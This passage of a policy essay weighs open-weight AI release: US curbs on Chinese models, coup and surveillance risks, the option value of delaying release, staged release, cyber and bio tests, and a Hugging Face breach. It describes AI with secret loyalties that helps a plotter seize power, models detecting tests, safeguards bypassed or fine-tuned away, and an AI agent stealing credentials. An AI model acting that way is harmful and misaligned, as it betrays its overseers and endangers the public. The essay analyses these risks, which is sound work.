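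Startups opposed restrictions, as did most of the large technology companies in their July letter. Zuckerberg added in August that restricting foreign open models would give Americans worse AI and centralize it. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quoted experts who saw the plan as a sign of American anxiety about losing a technological monopoly.

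Others oppose a ban but still want the risks addressed. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that the industry's campaign went too far, because rejecting a ban doesn't mean open models should be exempt from rules on reducing risk.

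The administration didn't impose a general ban, and by autumn the debate had moved to government purchasing and chips. Zhou describes two proposals to keep Chinese models out of government. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covers a separate bill to promote American open models.

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions | Restrict exports to DeepSeek and over 100 other companies | Panel approved them by June 2026; administration held off |
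| Bill on American open models | Promote their use and publicize the risks of Chinese ones | Advancing in Congress in September |
| China FIREWALL Act | Keep federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced on October 1 |
| Defense bill, section 1651 | Keep the Defense Department from using models linked to ten Chinese developers | In the Senate's version in October, not yet law |
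| Commerce chip rule | Limit Chinese companies' remote use of American chips | Issued on November 16 |

As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the annual defense bill, but only a committee had passed the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

Purchasing rules could reach much further than the government. Section 1651 also covers any model "substantially derived" from a restricted one through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. A software company that sells to both banks and the army would have to maintain two products or give up Chinese models altogether, and many would probably give them up. The rule would also be hard to apply, because developers have adapted Chinese models so often that a company using a model adapted several times may not know where it came from.

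The debate remains far from settled. The House committees' *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), released on November 20, compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecommunications equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it. The report's title says that China is trying to get American companies "addicted". Its first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models companies are running.

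The comparison with Huawei is partly right. Replacing a model can take months, and a renamed copy inside another product is harder to find than a radio on a tower. But a network depends on its supplier to maintain the equipment, while a downloaded model can run without contacting its developer. New license terms, which the committees see as the start of China's effort to exploit this dependence, mostly affect later versions. The committees' concern about behavior that ordinary tests may miss is better founded, because a company can have a copy of a model without knowing everything its developer trained it to do.

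### American leadership and other countries' independence

Many American advocates defend open weights both as a check on national dominance and as a way for the United States to lead. Zuckerberg wants the leading AI systems to "encode our values" and thinks distributing American systems widely is the best way to achieve this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly says that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards.

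These aims are compatible if leadership means that people in other countries choose American models. The United States would gain customers for its chips and influence over the defaults that other developers inherit, but it couldn't switch the models off. The aims conflict if leadership means having capabilities that other countries can't get. An essay in Lawfare argues that the United States can't stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. Zuckerberg's position is mixed, since he would let Americans use foreign open models but use chip controls to slow the labs that make them.

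The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". If Chinese open weights can make other countries dependent in this way, American ones can too. A smaller country would be safest with good models from several states that don't cooperate with one another. It would lose some of that safety if American models displaced Chinese ones, even if the American models were open.

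### How AI could help a small group take power

Competition between suppliers does little to protect people from their own rulers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* for Forethought, describe several ways in which AI could free a plotter from relying on soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order or leak the plan:

- A head of state or chief executive could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey that one person.
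- Someone involved in developing an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help that person take power.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's.

A plotter might use these advantages to take over an existing army, build a new armed force, or dismantle an elected government's checks one at a time. These methods can also support one another. For example, a group with exclusive access to the best hacking system could use it to tamper with military robots meant to obey the lawful government.

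Wider access to weights helps most when the danger is one group's exclusive access to powerful models. If courts, opposition parties and foreign governments had similar models, they could look for a plot and repair the systems it would exploit. But the paper is mostly concerned with capabilities well beyond those of commercially available models, and today's open models trail even those by months. Open weights would be an obstacle to a plotter only if the gap between open models and the plotter's stayed small or the plotter's advantage took a long time to use.

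Release would also help plotters who don't work for a leading laboratory. Suppose one group with exclusive access has a 10% chance of seizing power in a given year. If release reduces that to 0.5% but lets 20 groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%,

almost the same as before. With five such groups it would be about 2.5%. Release therefore reduces the danger only if it lowers each group's chance of success by more than it increases the number of groups that might try. Military coups have usually required control of troops, which few people have, so the number may stay small. An attack on automated weapons through a computer network could be open to many more people.

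Secret loyalties are harder to assess. Researchers can examine public weights and test them for years, which they can't do with a closed model. If an army says it uses the same model, an inspector can compare a short digital fingerprint of its file with that of the public version. But nobody can yet reliably find a well-hidden loyalty, even with the weights. The army would probably fine-tune its model on secret data, so the fingerprints would no longer match. Public weights would help mainly if the law also gave inspectors access to the version in use.

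Open weights would do almost nothing to stop a ruler from replacing people with obedient machines. Stopping that requires rules about who can command the machines and systems that refuse unlawful orders. Someone with the weights can remove such refusals by fine-tuning, so open release could even weaken this protection against a government that has robots but no capable model of its own.

### Whether rulers gain more than citizens

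Critics can go further and argue that public weights help a state more than its people, because the state has data centers, records and police. Consider a country of 10 million people who each send 50 messages a day. If a person could read 5,000 messages a day, the government would need 100,000 readers to check them all. At 40 tokens a message, a model would have to read 20 billion tokens a day. Qwen 235B cost $0.18 per million input tokens in 2025, so this would cost about $3,600 a day, not counting the model's short answers. The government wouldn't need to trust 100,000 people to keep the surveillance secret, and with downloaded weights it wouldn't need a foreign provider's consent either.

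A government can use an open-weight model to read its citizens' messages more easily than they can read the government's. A journalist could use the same model to search public contracts or leaked files, but the police can obtain far more records by law or force. Any evidence of a crime that the journalist finds matters only if somebody will publish it and a court will act on it.

Advocates reply that the US and Chinese governments, which have the most data centers, can already obtain strong models from companies under their jurisdiction, so withholding public weights would barely affect them. It would affect smaller authoritarian states more, but they could often buy access from whichever provider vetted its customers least. Withholding the weights would make much difference only if every capable provider refused to sell to these states.

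Public weights can also protect people from surveillance. A closed provider usually receives its customers' questions, and a government may demand the records. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer at home doesn't send their questions to anyone. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see what people tell their agents. That would protect many people who will never install a model, but they would have to rely on Meta to keep offering it.

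The balance probably depends on the institutions a country already has. Where journalists can publish and judges can rule against the government, a good model could help them catch abuses they would otherwise miss. If a ruler controls the courts and press, cheap surveillance is likely to be worth more to the ruler than private advice is to citizens, though opposition groups abroad might still gain from weights they could run without permission. This conclusion is weaker than Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence for everyone would let people check governments, because it depends on institutions that AI doesn't provide.

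### Giving governments new models early

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg warns that an imbalance of power between individuals and government could lead to a totalitarian state. To prevent this, he wants people to have their own superintelligence, restricted only "when truly required". Yet he also proposes that leading laboratories give the government intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and send technical staff to help use them. The government could then find and repair weaknesses in power grids and other critical systems before the public got the finished model.

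The proposal has a good reason behind it, since defenders need time to install fixes and attackers can use weights as soon as a developer publishes them. Early access gives defenders that time without a formal review, which might delay the release. Zuckerberg thinks delaying American models by even a month could help foreign competitors.

He also thinks the arrangement would avoid an imbalance of power because it wouldn't restrict or delay anyone else's access. But having a model before everyone else is itself a temporary imbalance, and the essay elsewhere allows that the government might need "some period of advantage". Zuckerberg calls a two-month lead incredibly valuable to a company, and it could also be valuable to a would-be dictator.

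The advantage would last longer over people who rely on open weights. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 to customers for ten weeks before publishing its weights. If the government had received a good checkpoint two months before the launch, it would have had the checkpoint for more than four months before anyone could download the model. By then it might have had a checkpoint of the next model. A government that always received new models early would stay ahead, even though each advantage was temporary.

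An unfinished model may also have fewer safeguards. Developers wait until late in training to do much of the work that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so an earlier checkpoint might help with almost anything. That would be useful to engineers who need to simulate an attack on a power station, but also to someone planning the kind of takeover that Forethought describes.

Several precautions would make the proposal more consistent with the warning about tyranny. Laboratories could let officials use checkpoints on the laboratories' own machines, record what the officials did, and limit the work to defense. Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, so a legislature's experts and outside auditors could have access at the same time as the security agencies. Wider access would increase the risk of a leak, but officials could no longer use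 the system without anyone else knowing what it could do.

Before Zuckerberg published his essay, the American government was already taking a larger part in deciding who gets new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were choosing which companies and institutions could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

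Publishing weights openly would take that choice away from officials, because nobody can choose who downloads them. But a government that sees every model before its release has time to pressure the developer not to publish it.

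## Irreversible release and misuse

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of them, and no government can recall them if the model later proves dangerous. The last premise of the anti-monopoly argument is that release does less harm than it prevents. This is hard to judge because the developer has to decide before anyone knows how people will use the model.

### Why nobody can recall a model

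When the first Llama model leaked in 2023, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people then copied them directly from one another's computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't remove those on private computers. Nobody has traced a disaster to the leak. But the first Llama was weak by today's standards, so the leak is better evidence of how weights spread than of how much harm they do.

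Even near-perfect cooperation wouldn't undo a release. Suppose 100,000 people download a model and the developer asks them all to delete it. If 99.9% agree, 100 copies remain, and anyone who kept one can upload it again. The people who refuse are also more likely than average to want the model for something harmful.

Open-weight models are also harder to repair. A company that hosts a closed model can correct a flaw for every customer at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version. Tse and colleagues point out that the correction works only where people install it. A hospital has good reason to replace a model that makes mistakes, but a criminal has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests. Fine-tuning a model on harmless material also sometimes weakens its safeguards by accident.

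The developer usually can't see how people use downloaded copies. It can't spot a suspicious series of questions or trace an attack to a particular user, so a lack of reported misuse is only weak evidence that none has happened. The signatories of the industry letter on Nvidia's website accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

### The value of waiting

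A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it can't undo a release. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, because the developer can learn more before it decides.

Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit *B* in each of two periods. With probability *p* the model turns out to be harmful and causes total harm *H*. If the developer waits one period, it finds out which kind of model it has and releases only a harmless one. Releasing at once is worth 2*B* − *pH* on average, and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*B*. Waiting is therefore better when

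*pH* > (1 + *p*)*B*.

If *B* is 10 and *p* is 5%, waiting is worth 9.5, and the two choices are equally good when *H* is 210. The developer should release at once if the possible harm is 100, but wait if it is 1,000, even though the model is 95% likely to be harmless.

This result depends heavily on the release being permanent. If the developer could withdraw a harmful model after one period, preventing half the damage, waiting would be better only if *pH* exceeded 2*B*, which means the harm would have to exceed 400 instead of 210.

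The example also assumes that waiting always reveals whether the model is harmful. If testing during the delay catches only a fraction *d* of harmful models, *pd* replaces *p* on both sides of the condition. With a possible harm of 1,000 and tests that catch one harmful model in five, the left side is 10 and the right side is 10.1, so releasing at once is slightly better. A delay therefore has little value unless someone uses it to learn about the model. That may be getting harder. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

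### When delay is irreversible too

Advocates of open weights can reply that waiting has permanent consequences of its own. A company or state might use the delay to gain a position that nobody could later challenge. If waiting brings lasting domination with probability *q*, and domination costs *L*, waiting is better only when

*pH* − *qL* > (1 + *p*)*B*.

The table keeps *B* at 10 and varies the other numbers.

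| *p* | *H* | *q* | *L* | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0 | n/a | 15 | 9.5 | Release |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0 | n/a | −30 | 9.5 | Wait |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | −30 | −0.5 | Wait |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | −0.1 | Release |
| 5% | 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | −30 | −40.5 | Release |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1% | 5,000 | −30 | −40.5 | Release |
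| 5% | 10,000 | 5% | 1,000 | −480 | −40.5 | Wait |

Nobody knows these probabilities, and reasonable estimates of them can lead to different answers. LeCun thinks warnings about misuse are overstated, so he would choose a low *p* or *H*. Zuckerberg would choose a high *q* or *L* because he thinks centralization is the greater danger.

But *q* is only the extra chance of domination that comes from delaying this model by one period. Someone might see a 30% chance that one company will dominate AI within ten years and still think that holding back one model for three months would hardly change it. Other open models would remain available in the meantime. Weights that are months old also do little to restrain a laboratory with a much stronger unreleased model, so delaying them a little longer can't reduce that restraint much.

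The case for a high *q* is stronger if every developer has to wait. A rule that delayed all open releases by three months would lengthen a capability lag of 4.4 months to 7.4 months. At the current pace of progress, the best closed models could then handle tasks about 4.2 times as long as open ones, instead of 2.3 times. A person could therefore favor delaying one unusually dangerous model while opposing a delay for all models.

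### Releasing in stages

Developers can widen access to a model in stages before deciding whether to publish its weights. Thinking Machines, the AI company behind the open-weight Inkling models, describes this approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It might first let a small group use a model through an API, so that defenders could look for weaknesses in their own systems. It could then let vetted groups fine-tune the model, let safety researchers examine its internal workings, and offer the public monitored access. It would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported doing so.

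This makes waiting cheaper because people get some of the benefit in the meantime. If hosted access provides a share *s* of the usual benefit and does no harm, waiting is better when

*pH* > (1 + *p* − *s*)*B*.

With *p* at 5% and *s* at 80%, the possible harm needs to exceed only 50 instead of 210. That value of *s* might be about right for a business that wants help with its software, but it would be far too high for a ministry that wants a model no foreign company can switch off, because hosted access doesn't provide that protection. Staged release therefore delays the benefit most important to the anti-monopoly argument. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the middle stages because it sells a fine-tuning service.

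Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, letting vetted security partners test the model before widening access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after releasing them.

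Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start by keeping a model closed. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks on its own from start to finish, and offered it only to selected organizations. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that those organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They say GLM-5.3, which appeared about four months after the announcement, has similar strengths.

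Defenders need time to repair flaws after finding them, so the length of their head start matters. Suppose they know of 10,000 flaws and repair half of the remaining ones every two months. After two weeks about 8,400 would still be open to attack, and after four months 2,500. Some would remain for years because nobody updates certain old equipment. The capability lag between closed and open models gives defenders this kind of preparation time, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If open developers catch up faster, defenders have less time to prepare.

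Early access also gives the developer the power to decide which defenders to trust, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. A small hospital or an unpopular news organization might need protection as much as a large software company but be much less likely to be invited. Independent auditors or several governments could share the decision, though each would slow it down and might have favorites of its own.

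### Measuring the extra risk

Seger and colleagues (2023) made the early case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that some models expected soon might be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers privileged access and giving the public a say in how companies govern their models. Much of the recent work on staged release follows this reasoning.

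Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied to such warnings in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by asking about a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it would add beyond what people could already cause with existing models and tools. They suggested that researchers first describe the threat, then consider how serious it already is without open models and what defenses exist. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, consider how hard the new danger would be to defend against, and state any remaining uncertainty.

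An open model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but so can a criminal or a closed model that doesn't recognize the purpose. The fraud must still get past email filters and banks' checks, and if those stop most of it, better writing may add little harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that many studies of misuse hadn't made this comparison, and Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't.

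Counting only marginal risk can change the result of the two-period example. Suppose a harmful model would be involved in 1,000 of damage, but 80% of that would happen anyway. The release adds only 200, so *pH* falls from 50 to 10, just below the 10.5 needed to make waiting worthwhile. The same correction applies to benefits. If an equally good open model already exists, releasing another adds less to competition and also helps criminals less.

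Most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to compare a new release with. Suppose each new open model makes some crime 10% easier than the last one did. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after ten releases the crime is about 2.6 times as easy as it was before the first. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the cumulative trend as well as each release.

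A comparison with closed models can also mislead. In a study described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. Opus 4.7 is little help to an attacker who can't get past those refusals, so an open model of similar ability adds more risk than a comparison of test scores would suggest.

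### Worst-case tests before release

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so testing only the version a developer intends to publish isn't enough. OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and let the biology version browse the web. Even these versions did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged below its "high" level of danger in both areas. gpt-oss raised the level of biological ability among open-weight models only slightly.

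Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models in much the same way. Four outside organizations examined them for different dangers, and the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions showed no dangerous abilities beyond those of existing open models. The company concluded that release wouldn't add material risk, partly because people could already download models at least as strong in these areas. It says it will need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

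These are better tests than asking a finished model to misbehave and counting its refusals. But each developer tested its own model and could use only the methods available at the time. People who have the weights can keep looking for better methods. If a new training method or agent harness makes the model twice as capable three years after release, the original test won't have measured that, and the developer won't be able to undo the release.

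### What current models can do in cyberattacks

Government testers have published the most detailed public evidence on recent open-weight models. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the attack by itself.

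UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave this test to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. On average, K3 reached step 17, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. Because K3 had only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

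Even a 10% success rate could be useful to a criminal willing to extort any company. By attacking 1,000 networks as weak as the simulated one, they could expect to break into 100. Real networks are usually harder to break into, though. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a path open.

The testers also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws, with their developers' outer safeguards switched off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats this result as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat, and contrasts it with a warning from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that such models would probably "significantly accelerate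 the threat landscape".

That reassurance was about K3, but GLM-5.3 came out the following month, and Fasano and colleagues say it can build complete attacks autonomously. In simulated tests, attackers got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this comparison deserves some caution, but other organizations have also found a large improvement. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security research company, saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超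 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Refusals offer limited protection even before anyone tampers with a model. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a criminal purpose. Security professionals do the same work legitimately, so a model that always refused such tasks would also fail many defenders.

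The expense of running large models deters some attackers, but a capable model can be cheap to rent. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models it tested. These prices are for controlled experiments and exclude what a criminal would have to pay to find victims and collect money. None of the tests measures how many real attacks open models have caused.

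### Why biology may be different

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use much the same skills. A model that finds a flaw can help repair it, and a software company can send the repair to millions of computers in a day. Criminals attack often because they can make money, so defenders get frequent evidence of what is working. Damage can be severe, but an organization with good backups can often recover.

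A defender can't repair human bodies the way a programmer repairs code. If someone used a model to help create a dangerous pathogen, researchers might need months to develop and test a vaccine while the disease spread. There could be just one attack, with no smaller ones beforehand as a warning. In the two-period example, biological misuse would probably have a lower *p* than cyber misuse and a much higher *H*.

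In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg says biological risk calls for humility because there are few precedents. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models. He also wants governments to approve treatments faster and to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

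Controlling materials is a good answer to irreversibility, since it would still work after everyone had the weights. A person who knows how to make something dangerous still needs equipment, ingredients and practice. Adjusting later is weaker, because it could change future releases but not remove the models already in circulation. The historical record is also limited evidence about rare disasters. Even if the chance of one were 5% a year, there would be about a 21% chance of 30 years without one. The record also comes from decades when would-be attackers had no expert AI to help them.

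Tests of current models leave much of this unsettled. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were accurate, and a confident wrong answer could delay an attacker.

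Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may also work better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings that a model learns from particular documents. A developer could leave those documents out of pre-training and still produce a model that is good at most other things. But leaving out knowledge of how programs fail would probably make a model worse at fixing them.

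O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. These models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted learning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Biderman, who had defended open release for EleutherAI, was one of the researchers, so the work was partly an attempt by advocates of open weights to make release safer.

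This protection has two large gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in a question or lets the model look it up. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a much more capable model might deduce some of what its developer filtered out. Even so, restoring knowledge a model never learned is harder than removing its refusals. Filtering could therefore permanently lower biological risk, while preparation time is more useful against hacking.

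### Setting a threshold for release

Developers would find these decisions easier to defend if they had rules before a model was ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a more detailed framework by Tse and colleagues. It asks developers to consider four things together:

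- the settings where people will use the model;
- who might misuse it or cause an accident;
- the most dangerous things it could do after skilled people had modified it;
- how well society could withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't restrict who uses it. They also allow for attackers who aren't experts, because one skilled team could remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves.

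The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model needs restricted or staged access, and developers should suspend the release of a red-zone model. The amount of testing needed also depends on what closed models can do. A model that would exceed them needs the most thorough testing and an outside audit, while one far behind them needs much less testing. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, society can only strengthen its defenses.

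The framework is useful mainly as a list of things a developer has to justify. It gives no numerical threshold, so two careful people could put the same model in different zones. It also depends on how resilient the receiving society is, but a developer can't publish weights for one society alone. A model that would be tolerable in a country with strict controls on dangerous materials will also reach countries without them. Lighter testing for models well behind the leaders makes less sense as the leaders improve, since next year's trailing model may be more dangerous than this year's best. The framework's fixed red lines guard against this only if someone tests whether models cross them.

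Z.ai helped write these rules and decides how to apply them to its own models. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staged release, while Fasano and colleagues describe it as released without meaningful safeguards. Both descriptions could be fair, because a developer can let partners test a model first and still release one that complies with most harmful requests. The framework gives safeguards limited weight, on the grounds that skilled people will remove them. By that reasoning, GLM-5.3's capabilities matter more than its refusal rate.

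### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face gives advocates of open weights a strong example of the harm that withholding weights can cause. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a computer that processed uploads. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend.

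An AI-assisted monitoring system helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion. To investigate, the company wanted AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading closed models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

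The company didn't yet know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI later reported that the attack came mainly from an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Other closed models refused to help investigate the attack, and a Chinese open-weight model was used instead.

Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It recommends that, before an emergency, defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves. Since GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading models, the incident is a stronger case for keeping good open models in circulation than for publishing every new frontier model immediately.

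Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders wider access. But Hugging Face would then need permission from the company whose model had attacked it, so someone worried about concentrated power could reasonably want an alternative.

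Other incidents show that keeping weights private doesn't keep a model harmless. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that critics pointed out that AI models had hacked other companies at least three times, and that one of those models was Meta's. Private weights can also leak. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's older models.

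A leak or theft gives the weights to someone who wants to misuse them, but not to hospitals and other defenders. If thefts were common, withholding weights would prevent less harm and put defenders at a greater disadvantage. But a spy agency that steals a model may keep it secret, while publication gives it to everyone. If a company has an accident with a model that only it holds, it can switch the model off and change how it runs tests, as OpenAI says it has been doing. It couldn't switch off thousands of copies on other people's machines.

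### How an incident could centralize control

A serious enough disaster could defeat the purpose of open release. If a downloaded model helped someone cause many deaths, governments might ban open weights and allow only a few licensed companies to develop advanced AI. Those companies would then face less competition than if developers had been more cautious from the start.

This possibility changes the two-period example because release can also lead to domination. If *c* is the chance that a disaster brings this about, waiting is better when

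*pH* + (*pc* − *q*)*L* > (1 + *p*)*B*.

In the earlier case, where *p* and *q* are both 5% and *H* and *L* are both 1,000, releasing at once was better, but waiting is better once *c* is above 21%. Even a person who ignores the direct harm and cares only about concentrated power should compare *pc* with *q*.

Politicians reacted quickly to the attack on Hugging Face, even though it did far less damage than such a disaster would. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach on July 23 when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have a technical way to throttle their systems. Developers could not throttle copies that other people had downloaded, so such a requirement would prevent open releases wherever it applied to them.

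OpenAI's prototype was a closed model, but its failure led to a proposal that could be hardest on open ones. Developers of open weights can't prevent that kind of backlash just by being careful with their own releases. They would also need laws that distinguish between the two kinds of failure. Better security at a laboratory might have stopped the July attack. A ban on publishing weights would not have affected the prototype, and it would have taken away the model that Hugging Face used to investigate.
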